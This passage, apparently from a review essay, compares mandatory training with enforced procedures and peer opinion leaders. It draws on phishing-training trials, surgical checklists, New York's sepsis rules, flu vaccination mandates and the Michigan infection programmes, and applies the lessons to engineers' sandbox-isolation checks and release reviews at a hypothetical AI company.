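The annual course is the part of the study closest to what most companies mean by mandatory training, and the evidence on it is weaker. Everyone had to take it, so there was no untrained group. However, employees' due dates depended on when in the year they had joined, so in any given month some had finished the course the week before and others nearly a year before. Earlier research had found that people forget much of what such courses teach within months, so if the course worked, those who had taken it recently should have clicked less.

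People who had taken the course recently were no less likely to click. For every 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking fell by 0.2%, a negligible change and the opposite of what we would expect if recent training helped. On average, 16% of staff were overdue, and they did no worse than people who had taken the course in the past month. The course may still give people a small, permanent benefit the first time they take it, which this comparison would miss.

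### A company where trained staff clicked more

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, reported a less favourable result. In their 15-month study, a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A randomly chosen half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email, for instance by entering a password. The page explained the mistake and offered an optional video and quizzes. The other half saw no training.

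The half with training clicked on 3,593 emails, roughly 6.1% of those they received, and the half without clicked on 3,087, roughly 5.2%. In the half with training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

Responses to a questionnaire suggested one reason. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page meant that the company had just blocked a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 recipients completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence.

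In the same experiment, the company randomly varied whether a warning appeared above the fake emails. Employees without a warning clicked 3,964 times. Those with a short, generic warning clicked 1,427 times, nearly two thirds less, and a longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion did not reduce clicks significantly further. The comparison probably overstates the warnings' effect, because the company put them only on its fake emails and some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. Even so, the difference is far larger than any produced by a training page.

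### A warning email compared with a training page

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tried to find out which part of embedded training changes behaviour. They randomly divided 4,554 employees of a Swiss company into nine groups, and the company sent each person three fake emails over six weeks. In some groups, people who made a mistake saw a training page. In others, they received a warning from the IT department the next morning, copied to their manager, that a second mistake would mean compulsory training. People in a control group were told nothing, not even that they had made a mistake.

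The table covers the people in four of these groups who entered a password in response to at least one email.

| Response to a mistake | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

People who saw the training page did better than the control group, mainly because fewer of them fell for all three emails (about ten people in the control group and one in the training group). These numbers are small. The warning did as well as the page at stopping people from entering their passwords and better at stopping them from clicking. People who received both did no better than people who received only one.

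Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a reminder and that its content adds little. That would also explain why their two trials disagree. In the second, emails came a few weeks apart, when a reminder might still be fresh, whereas in the first, eight emails were spread over 15 months. But the warning in the second trial included a threat and a manager's attention as well as a reminder, so we can't tell from that trial which of these made people careful.

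Some employees were also promised a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email. They reported no more emails than the control group did.

### Making people finish the course

Lain and colleagues tested mandatory training on employees who had received the warning and then made a second mistake. The employees had a week to complete the training, and their managers had to check that they did. These employees did no better than people who had made two mistakes and received nothing, or than those whose training was voluntary. But only about 20 people in the group that received just warnings made a second mistake, so the comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

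In a more informative group from the same trial, the IT department told employees the morning after a mistake to go through the training within a week, and supervisors enforced the deadline. Of these 146 people, 13.7% fell for two emails and none fell for all three. They did clearly better than the control group, but their results did not differ significantly from those of people who could close the page at once.

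Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a larger test at an American financial technology company. They randomly assigned staff to a compulsory course of video lectures with a quiz, to the same course with added exercises, or to a control group that took the course after the study. Everyone then received one fake email within three months. Of the 12,049 trained people, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the 462 untrained people, a gap that chance could easily produce. The exercises made no significant difference.

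The control group was small because the company had to train most of its staff to meet regulations. The gap has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so the course could have cut clicking by about two points, as the pages did in San Diego, without the trial detecting it. A large benefit is unlikely. There were hints that trained staff did better on the most convincing emails and worse on the easy ones, but the control group of 462 people, split over three levels of difficulty, was too small to confirm this.

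The most encouraging result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by one European group. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short corrective module before going back to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January 2024, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

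Everyone in this study was trained, so something other than training could explain the fall. Failure rates for individual emails ranged from zero to 36%, so a different mix of emails could move the monthly average a long way. About 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, which Tóth and colleagues credit to the immediate feedback. But in the 15-month experiment, where half of the staff had no training, 69% of the people who clicked once never clicked again. This suggests that most people who make one mistake don't repeat it within a year, whether or not they are trained.

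### Educational meetings for health professionals

Phishing may be an unusually hard test for training, because attackers design each email to fool a busy reader. The evidence from health care is broader. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, a review of 215 studies, concludes that educational meetings probably improve what health professionals do, compared with no intervention.

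The gains are modest. Across 65 comparisons involving 7,868 professionals, the average gain in following the recommended practice was 6.8 percentage points and the median was 4.0 (interquartile range 0.3 to 13). A few trials with large gains probably pull the average above the median. The median gain for opinion leaders is more than twice as high, but the two figures come from different trials on different topics.

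These meetings probably have advantages over a compulsory safety course. They tend to cover a particular clinical task that the audience performs often, whereas a company's annual course has to suit everyone from the receptionist to the head of research. Health professionals can also often choose which meetings to attend, so the results show what education can do but provide little evidence about the effect of making it compulsory.

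An engineer at an AI company who has never checked a sandbox for open connections may well learn how in a good half-hour session, and the health-care trials suggest that some engineers would then check more often. Training is probably less likely to help an engineer who knows how to check but doesn't bother, much like the employee who clicks on a phishing email after years of courses about phishing.

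### Weak content, lack of attention or resentment

Training might fail because the content is poor, because nobody pays attention, or because people resent having to take it. The cause matters because a company could respond by improving the course, changing the format or making the training voluntary.

The training's content probably explains some of the failure. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 university staff. Staff who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

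The increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or a simple rule of thumb, or pressed staff to report suspicious emails. It was slightly larger when the page showed the email with its warning signs marked. However, each page came with its own email, and nobody randomised the pairs, so the emails may explain some of these differences. Changing the content made little difference in the randomised trials, where the four pages in San Diego performed much alike, as did the two courses at the financial technology company.

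Lack of attention has more support, most clearly from the San Diego timings. Lain and colleagues also interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had fallen for at least two of the three emails. Almost all who had seen the training page remembered it, but almost all had closed it without reading it. Some had no time, and others felt they had learned all they needed once they saw that it was a test. The few who read it said they already knew the advice.

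This makes it doubtful that forcing people to pay attention to the course would solve the problem. In San Diego, people who had spent more time on training pages did not click less. The employees Lain and colleagues interviewed could describe the signs of a phishing email, but were not thinking about phishing as they worked through a full inbox. They lacked attention at the moment of the click, which fits the success of the warnings placed on the emails themselves. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends spending on technical measures instead, such as password managers that work only on the correct website.

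The idea that compulsion itself does harm has the least support. The clearest case of trained staff doing worse, in the 15-month experiment, involved a page that people were free to close, so compulsion cannot be the cause. The compulsory course at the financial technology company did not measurably increase clicking. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Gordon and colleagues (2019) of a compulsory course for hospital workers who had failed five or more phishing tests. Afterwards these workers still failed more often than their colleagues, but they had been selected for failing, so this doesn't show that the course made them worse.

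Some people resent compulsory training. The employees Lain and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the company should enforce it. Some wanted more tests, while one who already had many appointments and other courses called it "an additional burden". The vaccination experiments described earlier suggested that such resentment might make people less willing to do related things that remain voluntary. Reporting a suspicious email is a fair test of this, since employees rarely get into trouble for ignoring one. At the financial technology company, 9.7% of trained staff reported the fake email, compared with 8.9% of untrained staff, so the compulsory course did not seem to put them off reporting. But that result came from one course followed by one email. Resentment would be most likely to build up over years of compulsory courses, and none of these trials compared people who had sat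 through years of them with people who had not.

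## Do enforced procedures work where training does not?

Rules that require staff to do something specific have a better record than courses that staff only have to attend, but the record is uneven. After New York State told hospitals how quickly to treat sepsis, deaths fell more than expected from trends there and in other states. Almost all American health workers whose employers require a flu vaccination have one. But in Ontario, deaths barely changed even though hospitals reported using a surgical checklist in nearly every operation.

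Nobody tested these rules in a randomised trial. Governments and health systems usually impose a rule on everyone within a short time, so researchers have had to compare outcomes between years or places. This design is weaker than that of the opinion-leader trials.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, whether antibiotics were given within the past hour, and a final count of needles and sponges.

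Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues studied the spread of such checklists across Ontario (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014). From July 2010, the province's health ministry required hospitals to publicly report the share of operations in which they used a checklist. Of the 101 hospitals in the study, 37 began using one in April 2010 alone.

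| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Operations without an overnight stay | about 10% | about 61% |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Adherence | All six tracked safety steps for 34.2% of patients, then 56.7% | Hospitals reported a checklist in 92% of operations, later in at least 98% |

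In the eight hospitals, deaths fell by almost half. In Ontario, the odds of death fell by 9%, with a margin of error from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the change could be due to chance.

The eight-hospital study had no control group, and staff knew researchers were watching. The hospitals also received much more than the checklist. Each had a local lead, management backing, and information about its weak points from the first round of data. The local teams taught staff with lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the researchers visited every site. The local lead did much the same job as an appointed champion, so the study cannot separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the person promoting it.

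### Why deaths barely changed in Ontario

Some surgical teams in Ontario may have ticked the boxes on their checklists without doing the checks. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist, who argued that "gaming is universal" and that when a hospital requires a checklist, the person responsible for the paperwork will make sure it looks complete. He thought true use in Ontario was undoubtedly much lower than the reported 98%.

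The way hospitals collected the figure makes this plausible. A checklist coordinator, often an operating room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed the list, and the hospital then reported its own total. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Patients there had lower odds of dying only if their team had completed the whole list. But teams probably skipped items most often in the most urgent cases, so much of that difference may reflect how ill the patients were.

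Teams may also have completed the list honestly but without much thought. Ontario required no formal team training, and each hospital introduced the checklist in its own way, although 97 of the 101 ran some special programme or education. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach suggests that a mandate may not achieve what motivated hospitals achieve on their own. His team's data give this little support, because hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener, gained no more than those that adopted it late. But the date of adoption is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

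Atul Gawande, a surgeon who worked on the eight-hospital study, thought the Ontario study was too small. In The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don't*, he points out that it covered only three months after adoption and included many operations in which patients almost never die, such as eye surgery. Urbach and colleagues reply that a study of more than 200,000 operations had enough statistical power.

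Each side is right, but about effects of different sizes. The Ontario study was easily large enough to detect a halving of deaths, and its margin of error rules one out. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 290,000 operations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% fall, nearly three times as many as Ontario had. A fall of that size would still matter, because it would mean six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations.

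The true effect is also likely to be smaller in hospitals that were already fairly safe. In the four hospitals in wealthy countries, out of eight studied, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the clear reduction in deaths came from hospitals in poorer countries, where fewer of the safety steps had been routine.

The Ontario data cannot show which explanation is right, and more than one may be. The case makes the worry about "isolation verified" forms at an AI company more concrete. If engineers report their own compliance and management publishes the totals, a reported rate of 98% may mean only that engineers ticked the box on 98% of the forms. Launch software that checks the network settings directly would avoid this problem.

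### New York's sepsis rules

New York's 2013 sepsis regulations, called Rory's Regulations after a 12-year-old boy who died of sepsis, require every acute-care hospital to have a protocol for recognising and treating the condition. The protocol must provide for antibiotics within three hours and, for patients with signs of poor blood flow, intravenous fluids within six. Hospitals must also train their staff in the protocol and report adherence and patient outcomes to the state.

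Deaths from sepsis were already falling across the United States, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the rules. *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rules at the time. The study used records of about a million sepsis admissions to 509 hospitals between 2011 and 2015.

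In New York, the share of sepsis patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 26.3% before the rules to 22.0% after them, a drop of 4.3 points. In the other four states it fell from 22.0% to 19.1%, a drop of 2.9 points. The general decline does not explain the 1.4-point difference between the two drops.

That subtraction assumes that New York and the other states were improving at the same speed before 2013, but New York had been improving more slowly. Kahn and colleagues therefore extended each group's earlier trend into the years after the rules and measured how far actual deaths departed from it.

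Suppose deaths were falling by 0.2 points a quarter in a state before it passed a rule, and by 0.4 points a quarter in its neighbours. If those trends continued, deaths would fall over the next ten quarters by 2 points in the state and 4 points in its neighbours. If deaths actually fell by 4 points in both, subtracting one fall from the other would show no effect. But the state's fall was 2 points larger than its earlier trend predicted, while the neighbours' fall matched theirs, so the method's estimate of the rule's effect is a 2-point fall.

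After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, New York's sepsis death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected by the tenth quarter after the rules took effect, with a margin of error from 1.0 to 5.4. New York hospitals admitted nearly 19,000 sepsis patients in an average quarter, so that difference would mean roughly 600 fewer deaths in three months. The estimated death rate was lower than expected in all ten quarters, and the difference was statistically significant in seven.

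The method assumes that the old trends would have continued, and Kahn and colleagues had only nine quarters of earlier data to estimate them. When they kept only the states whose earlier trends resembled New York's, the estimated benefit was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample was smaller. The gap was already 2.0 points in the quarter New York issued the rules, which is early for new protocols to have had an effect. Hospitals may have started preparing when they first heard about the rules. Moving the start of the "after" period back by six months gave similar results.

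New York also had more deaths than the other states both before and after the rules. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the rules may mainly have corrected relatively poor care, so a state with good care might gain less. They could not tell whether the protocols, the training or the reporting made the difference, because the state introduced them together.

#### Side effects of a fixed rule

New York hospitals also used more central lines, tubes placed in a large vein, than trends elsewhere predicted. By the tenth quarter the gap was 4.8 points. Use in New York had barely changed, but it had dropped in the other states at about the time a large trial suggested that an aggressive form of sepsis treatment was unnecessary. Kahn and colleagues think the rules may have offset the same decline in New York. If so, rules meant to spread good practice also slowed hospitals in giving up an older one.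 This is a serious risk in AI safety, where a sensible test may be out of date within months.

*C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can cause, became less common than expected among New York's sepsis patients. The researchers had thought that hurrying antibiotics might make it more common.

An earlier American rule on pneumonia did have this kind of side effect. In an editor's note published with the study by Kahn and colleagues, Demetrios Kyriacou describes how the Joint Commission, which sets standards for American hospitals, wanted emergency departments to give pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours. The rule affected hospitals' payments. Later research found that doctors were diagnosing pneumonia in more people who did not have it and giving them unnecessary antibiotics, and the Joint Commission revised the rule. The doctors were following the rule, but it rewarded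 speed regardless of whether the diagnosis was right.

### Flu vaccination as a condition of work

A requirement can achieve high compliance when the act is simple and leaves a record, as with flu vaccination. In spring 2025, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveyed 2,650 American health workers. Meghani, Garacci and colleagues report in *Influenza and COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage Among Health Care Personnel* that 97.3% of those whose employer required a flu vaccination had received one that season, compared with 73.9% where the employer only recommended it and 42.6% where the employer did neither.

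CDC's *Influenza Vaccination Coverage Among Health Care Personnel* reports that in the 2019–20 season, coverage was 94.4% among workers with a vaccination requirement and 69.6% among those without one.

Employers that require vaccination differ in other ways from those that don't, so the gap overstates the effect of the requirement. Hospitals, for example, are more likely than nursing homes to require it, and their staff might have higher coverage anyway. But Meghani and colleagues found the same pattern within each type of workplace. In every type, coverage was at least 92.4% where employers required vaccination and at most 49.0% where they neither required nor recommended it.

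The data have other weaknesses. The respondents volunteered for internet panels and reported their own vaccinations, and people whose employer requires vaccination have a reason to say they complied. Some who refuse may also leave for another employer, which raises coverage without changing anyone's mind.

Even if these problems are large, they probably don't explain the whole 23-point difference between requiring and recommending. Persuasion by flu champions helped in the Canadian experiment, but nearly half of the staff remained unvaccinated.

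Convenience also matters. Where employers did not require vaccination, 73.0% of staff were vaccinated if their employer offered it at work, compared with 41.4% if their employer neither offered nor recommended it. Employers that offer vaccination often recommend it too, so convenience may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the difference suggests that a company should first make the safe action quick, then see how many engineers still skip it.

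Few safety practices at an AI company are as simple as a vaccination, which takes a few minutes once a year and leaves almost anyone able to tell whether it has happened. The isolation check is nearly as simple, but red teaming is not.

### Team training in veterans' hospitals

The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans, tried a mandate with much more support. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) describes a programme that began with volunteers in August 2006 and became compulsory in January 2007 for hospitals with surgery and intensive care.

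Each hospital spent two months preparing with the trainers, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend together. They learned to challenge one another about risks, in a style borrowed from aviation, and to use a checklist to brief before each operation and debrief afterwards. Hospitals had to introduce the briefings but could write their own checklists, and most wrote one for each surgical specialty. For the next year, the trainers phoned every quarter to coach the team and ask how many operations had included a briefing.

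The rollout took more than two years, which let the researchers compare 74 trained hospitals with 34 that had not yet been trained. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations. They fell by 7% in the untrained hospitals, from 15 to 14.

The trained hospitals started with a higher death rate than the untrained ones and ended with a similar one. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because hospitals with an unusually bad year tend to have a better one next. Neily and colleagues addressed this by comparing hospitals with similar starting points, and found that the decline was still about 50% greater in the trained group. But regional directors had requested training dates based on their hospitals' readiness, so the hospitals trained first may have been the best prepared to improve.

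Other results support the idea that the programme itself had an effect. Each extra quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, and each step up on a four-level scale of how widely a hospital held briefings was associated with 0.6 fewer. Hospitals reported their own briefings and nobody audited the reports, a weakness that may also have undermined Ontario's figures. But the death rates came from a separate national system, so hospitals could not lower them by reporting briefings they had not held. PSNet's *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (2014), a summary of a later analysis, reports that complications fell as well.

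Staff also had their own reasons to keep holding the briefings. In the follow-up interviews, 49 of the 74 hospitals reported that operating rooms ran more efficiently, and 30 reported that the first operation of the day started on time more often. Teams described finding out in a briefing that a patient was on blood thinners or that the right implant was missing.

The training was compulsory, like the phishing courses, and the formal session lasted only a day. But it taught people who worked together a routine they would use in their next operation, and someone phoned a month later to ask whether they were using it, whereas the course at the financial technology company ended with a quiz.

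### What measurement adds

Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviews 292 randomised studies in which professionals were shown how well they followed recommended practice. The researchers rated 46% of the studies at low risk of bias and 39% at high risk. In 81% of the studies, the feedback went to doctors, so the findings may apply less well to nurses, and even less well to engineers.

The large number of trials allowed the reviewers to examine which kinds of feedback work best. OHRI, an Ottawa research institute to which several of the reviewers belong or have belonged, recommends giving people figures about their own work instead of their team's, and choosing measures with plenty of room for improvement. It also helps to involve respected peers, to deliver the feedback in more than one way, and to compare people with the best performers instead of the average. These comparisons between trials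 are exploratory, because trials that used respected peers may have differed in other ways.

The advice about respected peers fits the heart-attack trial in Minnesota, where hospitals in which opinion leaders discussed the figures did better on two of the four drugs than hospitals that only received their figures by post. Figures are harder to dismiss when a trusted colleague brings them up at a meeting.

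At an AI company, giving individual figures would mean telling an engineer, for example, that she ran the isolation check before 11 of her last 20 tests, while the most careful engineers ran it before all of theirs. If she saw only her team's average, it might look respectable, and she could assume that other people had missed the checks. But if managers use individual figures to punish people, engineers have a reason to make their figures look good and may become less willing to report their own near misses.

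### What the successful rules have in common

The rules that seem to have worked each required something another person could see: an injection, antibiotics within three hours, a conversation before the first cut. People could also see whether Ontario's checklist was carried out, but the hospital's own staff recorded this and no outsider checked.

Whether hospitals measured results may explain more of the difference. New York's hospitals had to report deaths as well as adherence, and the veterans' hospitals already had reliable figures on deaths. Ontario's rule required hospitals to report whether teams had used the checklist, so a hospital could do well on it without making surgery safer.

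The evidence that rules need a penalty is weaker. Of these cases, only the flu requirement applies directly to each member of staff. The account of the veterans' programme describes coaching calls but no punishments. Ontario did attach a consequence, because anyone could look up a hospital's figure, but this may have encouraged staff to tick the boxes. A penalty is most likely to help when someone other than the person facing it supplies the measurement.

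Local support was strongest in the veterans' hospitals and the eight-hospital study, where someone on site led the work and staff could adapt the checklist. New York left each hospital to develop its own protocol and required it to train its staff. But most of Ontario's hospitals also ran some kind of education, so local support alone does not seem to guarantee improvement. These cases are too few and differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most.

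They do suggest that a company should provide more support for steps that are easier to fake. A software check on an open connection needs little support once it works. A release review, in which a colleague decides whether a model is safe enough to launch, is much more like a surgical briefing, because the reviewer can sign the form without asking any awkward questions. The company would have to teach reviewers how to ask such questions and check later whether they had.

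## What happens when the two are compared directly or combined?

Direct evidence is scarce, and most of it tests only a weak form of mandate. In a Canadian trial, opinion leaders changed how doctors managed births while audits and department meetings did not, but only four hospitals had opinion leaders. Flodgren and colleagues searched for trials up to July 2018 and found two that compared opinion leaders alone with another single measure, and five that added opinion leaders to measures both groups received. Those measures were lectures, performance feedback and simulated patients, not rules that staff had to follow.

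The rest of the evidence comes from two large programmes to reduce bloodstream infections, in which a management-led campaign serves as a proxy for a mandate. Together, the studies suggest that peers and management achieve more jointly than either does alone.

### Opinion leaders and audits in Canadian maternity care

In the late 1980s, a Canadian guideline recommended that doctors offer vaginal birth to more women who had previously had a caesarean section. Lomas and colleagues (1991) tested two ways of getting doctors to follow it in 16 community hospitals, one from each of 16 randomly chosen counties, with 76 doctors in total. *Clinician-centred interventions to increase vaginal birth after caesarean section (VBAC)* (Lundgren, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes each group's results.

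Four hospitals each had an opinion leader, whom the researchers identified by surveying the doctors. The leaders sent their colleagues a binder containing the guideline, followed by two sheets on points that worried the doctors. Each leader also hosted a meeting with an outside expert, and for a year kept up formal and informal contact with colleagues and recorded it in a logbook.

Another four hospitals used audit and feedback. Each department agreed on its own criteria for when to perform a caesarean, adapted from the guideline. The hospital then checked the records of every woman who had previously had a caesarean against those criteria, and the whole department met every three months to discuss the discrepancies.

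The eight control hospitals received the guideline once by post. A short letter pointed out that the national obstetric society had endorsed it, and asked doctors to put it into practice.

| Group | Hospitals | Eligible women | Gave birth vaginally, over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion leader | 4 | 739 | 25% |
| Audit and feedback | 4 | 524 | 12% |
| Guideline by post | 8 | 1,233 | 14% |

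The audits had no more effect than the letter. About 80 more of the 739 women in the opinion-leader hospitals gave birth vaginally than would have at the control rate. The overall caesarean rate fell only in the hospitals with opinion leaders, and the researchers found no harm to patients that they could attribute to the programme.

This was a difficult decision for doctors. A later analysis cited by Lundgren and colleagues found that planning a vaginal birth after a caesarean lowers the mother's risk of dying from 1.34 to 0.38 per 10,000, but raises the baby's from 5 to 13 per 10,000. In the Minnesota heart-attack trial, opinion leaders did not change the use of the drug that required the most judgement. But the Canadian result suggests that respected colleagues can sometimes shift a difficult decision, at least when a national society has already issued a recommendation.

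The main weakness is the small number of hospitals. The four opinion-leader hospitals had one leader each, so one unusually persuasive doctor could have produced much of the result. Flodgren and colleagues also fault the analysis for not accounting for clustering by hospital.

With about 185 eligible women per hospital and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the design effect described in the first section would be 1 + 184 × 0.05, or about 10. The 739 women would then provide about as much information as 70 independently sampled women, and the 11-point lead over the control hospitals would fall just short of statistical significance.

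### Why an audit is a poor stand-in for a mandate

Like a mandate, the audits covered every doctor in the department, measured what doctors did and took place on a fixed schedule. But the doctors wrote the standard themselves, judged their own results and, as far as the published descriptions show, faced no consequence for ignoring the results. A department could have agreed on criteria close to its existing practice, and the audit would then have found little to correct.

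At an AI company, the equivalent would be a team that decides for itself when a sandbox needs checking and reviews its own logs every quarter. The Canadian trial did not test anything like software that stops a test from launching until the sandbox has been checked. With such software, the team's own view of the check would matter much less.

The letter to the control hospitals was arguably closer to the way many companies issue policy. It came from outside the department, carried the authority of a national body and asked everyone to comply. The trial is therefore better evidence for the advantage of trusted colleagues over memos than for their advantage over rules.

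A New York programme came closer to outside control. Teams of three or four doctors and nurses visited 45 hospitals, interviewed staff, examined birth records and left written recommendations. Between 1988 and 1993, vaginal births after a caesarean rose by 14.6% in these hospitals and by 12.7% in 120 hospitals that the teams did not visit, a difference that could be due to chance. The visitors were from the same professions as the staff, but they were strangers who inspected the hospital and left. Recommendations from such visitors may have little effect if nobody on the ward takes them up.

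### Opinion leaders compared with, and added to, other measures

The Canadian trial is one of two behind Flodgren and colleagues' estimate that opinion leaders alone outperformed another single measure by 13.8 percentage points. The other, by Hong and colleagues (1990), covered nurses' care of urinary catheters on six wards of a Hong Kong hospital. Nurses with an opinion leader followed good practice 12 percentage points more often than nurses who attended a standard lecture. In the Canadian trial, opinion leaders outperformed audit by 15.5 points, a figure that counts attempts at vaginal birth as well as successful ones.

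The 13.8 is the midpoint between 12 and 15.5. It is the largest gain in the review, but neither trial reported baseline rates that the reviewers could adjust for, and neither analysis accounted for clustering.

In the five trials that added opinion leaders to other measures, the median gain was smaller, at 7.1 points (interquartile range −1.4 to 19). Flodgren and colleagues think this comparison may come closest to the leaders' true effect, because both groups received the other measures. The lower end of the range is below zero, so on some outcomes the leaders' colleagues did slightly worse than the comparison group.

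Three of the five trials, including the Minnesota trial, added opinion leaders to audit and feedback. They are the review's closest test of adding peers to a management system, and their gains ranged from 7 to 13 percentage points. If management at the invented AI company already sent each team its figures, a gain of 7.1 points from adding opinion leaders would mean about 14 more isolation checks per 200 tests.

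The Hong Kong trial also had a group of nurses who received both a lecture and a leader. They did 25 points better than nurses who had only the lecture, while nurses with only a leader did 12 points better. Adding the lecture to the leader therefore improved results by about 13 points. If that result is right, the lecture and the leader had different effects. Perhaps the lecture taught nurses the technique and the leader got them to use it. But the trial covered six wards in one hospital, or two per group if the groups were equal, so the difference could easily reflect which wards had the better head nurse.

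### Michigan's infection programme

Intensive care patients often have a central line, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. From 2004, Michigan hospitals tried to prevent these infections with five practices, including washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing lines that patients no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 for every 1,000 days that patients had a line in place to 1.4 after 18 months (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006).

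*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) argues that the simple checklist often credited in newspapers and magazines was only one part of a programme that made infection control a shared professional cause. Forty intensive care units volunteered at first, and others asked to join as word spread, until the programme covered 85% of Michigan's intensive care beds. Staff from all the units met every six months at residential workshops of up to 500 people. Over time, the units ran more of the meetings themselves, told one another what had worked and discussed how to handle colleagues who refused to follow the practices.

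The workshops also tried to change how staff thought about infections, which many had regarded as an unavoidable part of intensive care. Speakers told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They then showed that infection rates varied widely between units, which implied that the worse ones could improve.

Management was heavily involved too. Each hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter of commitment, and each unit had to name a doctor, a nurse and an executive to promote the programme. Units also had to send in infection figures every month and let their project leader spend about a tenth of their working time on the programme. The organisers relied mainly on persuasion, but occasionally threatened sanctions against units that fell behind. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think a purely grassroots campaign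 might have done worse, because groups left to organise themselves often reproduce existing hierarchies, and some members go unheard.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues' account of the peer community is plausible, but it is still a theory. They reconstructed the reasons for success afterwards because nobody had observed the units at the time, and two of the five researchers had helped to run the programme.

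### The same practices in England

Between 2009 and 2011, England's National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, tried to repeat the result in a programme called Matching Michigan. Nearly every intensive care unit in the country took part.

| | Michigan | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | A university and the state's hospital association | A government agency |
| Contact between units | Workshops every six months and frequent calls | Two training days, then poorly attended online sessions |
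| Novelty of the practices | The checklist was new to the units | Already national policy since 2007 |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days, adult units | 7.7, then 1.4 | 3.7, then 1.48 |
| Comparison group | None | Units waiting to join, which improved as fast |

Infections fell by 60%, and England matched Michigan's final rate. But the units joined in four stages, and each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached. The programme did not target infections that patients had caught before they came to intensive care, but those fell just as quickly. The programme's own evaluation therefore could not show that it had added anything to a decline already under way.

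Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff for *Explaining Matching Michigan*. They found that the programme had transformed one unit and boosted existing efforts in five. Staff in the other 11 programme units credited it with little of what they did.

Many staff saw the programme as one more order from the government. Hospitals had spent years under infection targets that staff described as harsh, and some suspected that managers would use the new figures to shame them. One senior doctor said it was "dumped on top of us from above". In another unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". A minor new instruction to wear hats while inserting lines annoyed doctors who thought the evidence for it was poor.

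Where executives only chased units for their figures, the programme could become paperwork. A senior nurse said that after emails asking why the data were late, staff went "back to just tick boxing". Ontario's surgical checklists raise the same worry, and here observers heard it from staff. Only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist while inserting a line, instead of filling it in afterwards, and only two consistently used it that way.

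### What happened in the units that improved

The unit that changed most had a high infection rate that its staff had not known about until they began collecting data. A young consultant formed a team of doctors and nurses to reduce infections. Nurses watched each insertion with the checklist and had explicit permission to interrupt. The consultants let nurses observe them too, so that junior doctors could see the rules applied to everyone. The unit reported that infections fell to zero.

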